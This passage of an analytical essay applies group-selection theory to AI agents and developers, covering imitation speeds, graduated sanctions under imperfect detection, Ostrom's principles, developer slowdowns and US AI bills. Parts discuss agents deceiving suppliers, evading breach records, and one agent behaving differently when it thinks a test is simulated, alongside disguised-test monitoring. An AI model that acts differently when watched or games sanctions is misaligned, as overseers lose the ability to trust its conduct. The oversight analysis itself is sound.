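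When a model learns from many others, its traits are also harder to trace to a source. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* recounts a similar criticism of theories of cultural selection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People learn from many others, so a practice often has no clear parent, and selection has no distinct lineages to act on. Moonshot's alleged sources include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so if Kimi K3 turned out to be unusually honest, it would be hard to tell which of them the honesty came from.

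If capabilities spread and constraints do not, developers still differ in how constrained they are, but their growth rates differ less. Suppose customers choose a constrained developer mainly because its model is the most capable. A rival that distils the model can catch up in capability without becoming more careful, and those customers then have less reason to stay. The between-group variance in constraint is unchanged, but each unit of constraint adds less to a developer's growth, which weakens selection between developers just as lower variance would.

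### How quickly groups are replaced

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the best-known estimate of the speed of selection between human groups. In 1995 they used records of warfare among clans in New Guinea to calculate how long a custom that helps a group would take to spread if it spread only when groups with the custom replaced groups without it. They found that it would take at least 500 to 1,000 years.

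Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared per 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. If clans without a helpful custom disappear at the median rate, clans with it never disappear, and randomly chosen surviving clans replace the lost ones, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. At that rate, the custom takes 24 generations, or about 600 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%.

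Larger groups are replaced even more slowly. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which Turchin takes as a sign that whole language groups rarely replaced one another, even though their clans fought constantly. Similarly, AI firms can fail within a few years of their founding, but a country with badly behaved agents will almost certainly still exist in 20 years.

A group's members and practices can also survive after the group disappears. Richerson and colleagues note that most members of a defeated New Guinea clan survived and joined other groups. Careless practices can outlive an AI company in the same way, as Character.AI's chatbots may outlive the company.

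### Why imitation is faster

Imitation works faster because no group has to fail first. The arithmetic for the clans also applies to firms that drop a practice and copy a random other firm. If a sixth of the firms without a helpful practice did this every quarter, the practice would spread from 10% to 90% of firms in six years, or in two years if a sixth did it every month.

Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, showed that a norm that benefits groups can spread quickly when people imitate successful neighbours, including those in other groups. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, asks whether this is really group selection, since a trait that spreads inside a new group presumably benefits the individuals who adopt it. In this model it does, but only after enough of the group has adopted it, as in a stag hunt. Imitation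 brings the group to that point, and self-interest then spreads the norm further. Self-interest never favours a constraint that always puts an agent at a disadvantage. A firm can copy such a constraint from a rival, but will start losing it at once if its agents compete for work.

Imitators also have to see what they are copying. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of lobster crews, who can notice a radio antenna on a neighbour's boat and buy one. They can't see good bookkeeping, which might spread only because crews without it go out of business. Similarly, competitors can see a published audit and copy it, but they can't see an agent's private habit of telling suppliers the truth. Unless someone made that habit visible, it would spread more slowly, as businesses without it failed.

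Faster imitation between groups also makes them more alike. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, the practice that was better for groups spread only when people learned from their own group about 90% of the time or more. Conditions are favourable when groups seldom copy one another and adopt a practice only after it has clearly succeeded elsewhere.

### Days, months and years

Changes within AI firms and between them happen at very different speeds:

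| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| An operator rewrites an agent's instructions | Minutes |
| A Chinese open-weight model reaches the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| The US Defense Department moves 90% of its classified AI work off Claude | 6 to 7 months |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework (2023–24) | 8 months |
| The EU's duties for high-risk AI go from proposal to application | More than 6 years |
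| UN talks on autonomous weapons lead to an agreement to start developing rules | 13 years |

The House Homeland Security Committee also says that replacing models derived from Chinese ones can take months of work. The safety frameworks are the clearest case of a constraint spreading by imitation, although they bind developers rather than agents.

Cooney's threshold illustrates how much these speeds matter. In the earlier example, where groups replicated a hundredth as often as individuals, cooperation survived only if payoffs affected groups more than 25 times as strongly as individuals. Firms are in roughly that position if they reallocate work among their agents every week but displace one another only every two years. If they copied whole practices from one another every quarter, payoffs would need to affect firms only just over three times as strongly as agents.

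These figures apply only where a firm's agents differ and compete. If each firm's agents are identical, slow change between firms does no harm. Countries are in a worse position because many firms compete inside each one every day, and laws take years to respond.

### A handful of developers

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so luck can easily outweigh any effect of constraint. Suppose two of five developers build constrained agents, and that this adds five percentage points to their annual growth. Growth also varies between developers for other reasons, such as funding, computing power and lucky research results, with a standard deviation of 50 points. The constrained pair then has a 54% chance of growing faster on average than the other three. If there were 500 developers and 200 of them were constrained, the chance would be 86%.

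A developer with far more computing power than its rivals may win most of the market however its agents behave, and their conduct then spreads along with their skill. With five developers and a few years of data, an analyst would struggle to separate the effects of honesty from those of greater computing power.

Losing a developer also leaves less variation for later selection to act on. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* found that simulated populations had fewer distinct cultural variants when their local groups died out more often. If there are only five developers, one merger or bankruptcy could remove the only one with a particular constraint. New companies can restore some variety, especially when their founders left an older company because they disagreed with how it was run. But training a leading model is so expensive that few new companies can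 test their approach at that scale.

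## Rules and agreements that shift the balance

People can use rules and agreements to change how agents, firms and countries compete. These can change each of the quantities that determine whether constrained agents gain overall, or change which agents compete as a single unit.

| What changes | Measures that change it |
|---|---|
| An agent's private gain from dropping a constraint | Audits, fines, a lasting record of breaches |
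| The group's gain from keeping it | Purchasing rules that favour audited agents, certificates that customers can check |
| Variance between groups | Running one audited model throughout a firm, letting states go beyond a national minimum |
| Size of the competing unit | Rewarding agents for their firm's results, agreements that bind rival firms or countries |

### Penalties that grow with each breach

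Harré models how an institution can remove the private gain from defecting. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each serves one year in jail, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does.

Harré then counts each player's defections, k, and adds λ × k years to a player's sentence when they defect, where λ sets the severity. Defecting otherwise saves one year, so it lengthens the sentence once λ × k exceeds 1. If λ is 0.3 and k counts only earlier defections, the first defection saves a full year, the second 0.7 years, the third 0.4 and the fourth 0.1. A fifth would add 0.2 years.

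Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid even lightly punished breaches, because each breach raises later penalties. In this example they have no reason to, because a player who defects four times and then stops saves 2.2 years and never serves the larger penalties, unless the other player retaliates. Harré also suggests letting the counter fade, so that an occasional lapse does not count forever. That helps an honest agent that made a mistake, but a calculating one could wait for its record to clear and then defect again.

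The model assumes that the institution catches every defection. Suppose it catches each one with probability q, and only those it catches bring a penalty and count towards k. The expected penalty is then q × λ × k, so defection pays until k exceeds 1/(q × λ). With λ still at 0.3:

| Chance of detection | Recorded breaches before defection stops paying | Average number of actual breaches |
|---|---|---|
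| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 14 |
| 20% | 17 | 85 |
| 10% | 34 | 340 |

Halving the chance of detection roughly quadruples the number of breaches, because it halves the expected penalty and makes the record grow half as fast. Harsher penalties help only up to a point, because an agent with a clean record faces no penalty the first time it is caught. At 10% detection, it will break the rule ten times on average before it has any record, however large λ is. Deterring it from the start would require the first recorded breach to add more than ten years for a gain of one. That penalty would be very hard on an honest agent that an auditor had wrongly accused, so graduated sanctions suit firms that monitor their agents well.

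The record of breaches also has to outlast any single copy of an agent, because otherwise an operator can delete an agent that has four breaches and start an identical one with none. Attaching the record to the model and to the firm that runs it would prevent this, provided the firm could not rename the model to escape its record.

### Ostrom's principles and Harré's cases

Graduated sanctions are one of eight design principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures, without ruining them. Harré treats the principles as ways to reduce destructive competition inside a group while leaving room to experiment. For a firm's purchasing agents, they might look like this:

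| Ostrom's principle | Possible version for purchasing agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register of the agents that may spend the firm's money |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Different disclosure rules for auctions and private negotiations |
| A say for those whom the rules affect | Staff and suppliers can propose changes |
| Accountable monitoring | Auditors read the agents' emails as well as their invoices |
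| Graduated sanctions | A smaller budget after one lie, removal after several |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A supplier can challenge a false quote within days |
| Outside recognition of the right to self-govern | A regulator accepts the firm's own audits and spot-checks them |
| Nested layers | The team, the firm and the regulator each enforce part of the rules |

In Harré's model, rules spread among firms according to the value they add minus the cost of monitoring and enforcing them. A rule that raises the value of a firm's work by 3% but costs 4% to enforce will disappear, even if it makes every agent honest. Tit-for-tat, in which each agent repeats its partner's last move, needs no central monitor. But agents must be able to detect when a partner cheats, and they bear the losses when it does.

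Harré offers trading firms and Amazon as empirical support. He describes the circuit breakers that halt automated trading, and the limits on the size of a trader's position, as graduated sanctions. Neither quite fits, since a circuit breaker is triggered by price movements, not by anyone's record. He also writes that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes (sudden collapses in price). The source he quotes for this is a law-journal note that recommends closer supervision of the largest high-frequency traders, not a measurement of crashes.

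In the Amazon case, a scheduling algorithm gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which technically complied with company policy. By Harré's account, absences and safety incidents rose, workers protested and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. He blames the lack of several of Ostrom's principles, since workers had no say in the design and no quick way to dispute a schedule. His explanation is plausible, but he chose the case knowing how it ended, and he doesn't compare it with similar systems that had the missing safeguards.

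His third case is ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. It does follow several of the principles and has lasted since 1998, but it has no serious rival, so its survival is weak evidence about selection between institutions. All three cases illustrate the theory better than they support it. A real test would score many firms on the eight principles, then count their agents' breaches.

### One developer acting alone

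A firm can adopt a constraint before anyone requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

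In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026) thinks this is a slight underestimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay takes up half of its lead, but dangerous capabilities are postponed much less because its researchers carry on with the models they already have and its rivals don't stop at all. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which were the reasons for the delay.

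Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
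|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

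Some developers have reserved the right to relax their standards if rivals don't match them. Anthropic said in its October 2024 safety policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

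Such a clause is a form of conditional cooperation, which can encourage restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it also means that one careless developer can weaken the standard for everyone. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance per year of a careless release, there is a 41% chance each year that at least one will give the others an excuse to relax their standards.

### Whether acting alone helps

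The argument from example is that firms copy each other's good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance.

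The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. But by early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, saw no new laws and "no real enforcement".

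Outside evaluation of AI developers seems to be moving from a voluntary example to a requirement. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The order of events fits Amodei's account, though the government may have had its own reasons.

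Acting alone can also produce evidence. Anthropic's 14-day wait should show whether a developer can keep a new model out of its own research, and how much doing so slows the developer down. Lifland values the wait partly as practice.

A third reason is bargaining position. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, challenged the idea that AI companies need government permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). A company that has already slowed down can answer that challenge, and it has less to lose from a law that makes its rivals slow down too.

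One argument against a developer slowing down alone is that it would grow more slowly than its rivals, and so be selected against, unless customers, staff or investors made up the difference. Amodei concedes that a leading company, though better able to raise other companies' standards, also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard that he considers far too low. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

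So far the sacrifice seems significant for Anthropic but too small to change the race. Its main value is probably what governments and other developers learn or copy from it.

### Rules for every developer

A rule that slows every developer by the same proportion leaves their shares unchanged, so nobody loses ground by complying. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. The letter had 1,386 signatures by September.

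Amodei's November plan is more specific. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would limit how fast AI could speed up its own development, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. On the same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

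Members of the US Congress have put forward three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
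| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would change more of the incentives than the other two. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would reduce the private gain from carelessness. Violations would also bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act's limits on capability growth would reduce what any developer can gain by racing.

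The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would do so only after 18 months. A developer that releases a new model every three months would have released six by then.

None of the three bills is law. Their prospects should improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the White House may resist them (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). An American law would also leave foreign developers free to race. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

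### Who benefits from the rules

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while small firms with many custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports his argument, since a compliance bill of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 50% for one that earns $20 million.

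One reply is to make duties depend on a developer's size, as the original FRONTIER Act did when it was introduced in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But exempting small developers leaves a gap, because someone who downloads a model can customise it and remove its safeguards. Lighter duties for small firms, such as reporting serious incidents, would cost less than a full audit and still give regulators some warning.

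Large developers can also capture the rules by keeping them weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions after safety advocates objected.

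Amodei's November plan goes against Anthropic's interests in several ways. It would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and a developer that complied with federal rules could still be liable for harm. This makes the simple version of Sacks's charge less convincing. But the October draft is still a good reason to judge Anthropic by the bill text it supports rather than by its chief executive's essays.

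### Uniform rules and useful differences

If every firm has to follow the same practice, none can gain by dropping it, but they also can't find out whether another practice works better. Suppose five firms audit their agents in different ways, and the audits catch 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of breaches. A regulator that picked one method at random and made it compulsory would catch 36% on average. If it waited a year, compared the results and required the best method, it would catch 70%.

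During that year, however, the worst firm would miss nine breaches out of ten. This may be acceptable if the breaches are false quotes to suppliers, because most of the harm falls on the firm and the people it deals with. It is a bad trade-off if a single breach could cause a shared catastrophe. It therefore makes most sense to keep rules uniform for the most dangerous capabilities and let them vary where failures stay local.

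A minimum standard can combine a shared requirement with room for variation. A regulator could require firms to catch at least half of the breaches that inspectors plant, and let each firm choose its method. The three proposals in Congress would similarly let states go beyond the federal rules. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, too much copying between groups stopped the better practice from spreading. This is a reason to let different rules run side by side for a fixed period before standardising them.

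### Making everyone one group

The institutions Hendrycks considers include goal subordination, regulation and an "AI Leviathan". Under goal subordination, an agent puts the goals of a larger organisation ahead of its own. The AI Leviathan would be a group of cooperating AI agents powerful enough to restrain any agent that turned on others. It is named after Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who is strong enough to keep the peace among everyone else.

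A Leviathan would enlarge the competing group until it had no rivals. Competition between groups would then reward neither hostility to outsiders nor restraint, and no better-behaved group could replace the Leviathan if it went wrong. Its member agents might still compete with one another for computing power or influence, so selection within the group could erode their constraints. Whoever controlled the Leviathan could also decide which constraints to enforce, and might prefer obedience to honesty.

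Hendrycks illustrates how much such an arrangement would depend on the people in charge. In his optimistic story, a fictional company, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops an alternative. All goes well because its researchers are trustworthy and power does not corrupt them. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable.

The power to block a model raises a smaller version of the same problem. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers that governments, rather than developers, weigh the risks to the public. The power would at least be harder to abuse if the evaluators who test a model were separate from the officials who can halt it, and if courts could review both.

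### Signs that a rule is failing

A fall in recorded breaches could mean that agents behave better or that they hide more. Comparing records from two independent sources can help show which. Suppose a firm's auditors find 40 false quotes in a month and its suppliers report 30, with six on both lists. The auditors found six of the suppliers' 30, so they seem to catch about 20% of false quotes, which puts the true total near 200. If both sources tend to notice the same obvious lies, the true total is higher. The estimated detection rate can also be used in the sanctions model, where at 20% an agent could commit dozens of breaches before stopping.

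If firms were relocating, the share of constrained agents would rise where the rule applies and fall elsewhere. Firms can also avoid a rule without moving, by keeping their models just below its size or capability threshold. A cluster of models slightly under the threshold would strongly suggest that they are doing this. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness. It covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could divide one large advance into many small ones. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

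Regulatory capture is harder to measure, but warning signs include requirements that match what the largest developers already do, evaluators who depend on those developers for work, and years in which no large developer fails a test while small ones leave the market.

Finally, an agent may comply only when it recognises a test. Fable 5's excuse that its customers were simulated suggests that an agent's belief about whether a situation is real can affect its conduct. Inspectors can compare how an agent behaves in announced tests and in tests disguised as ordinary work. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary jobs has only a 0.2% chance of passing all 300 of a set of disguised tests. But this works only if the agent can't recognise the disguised tests, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.
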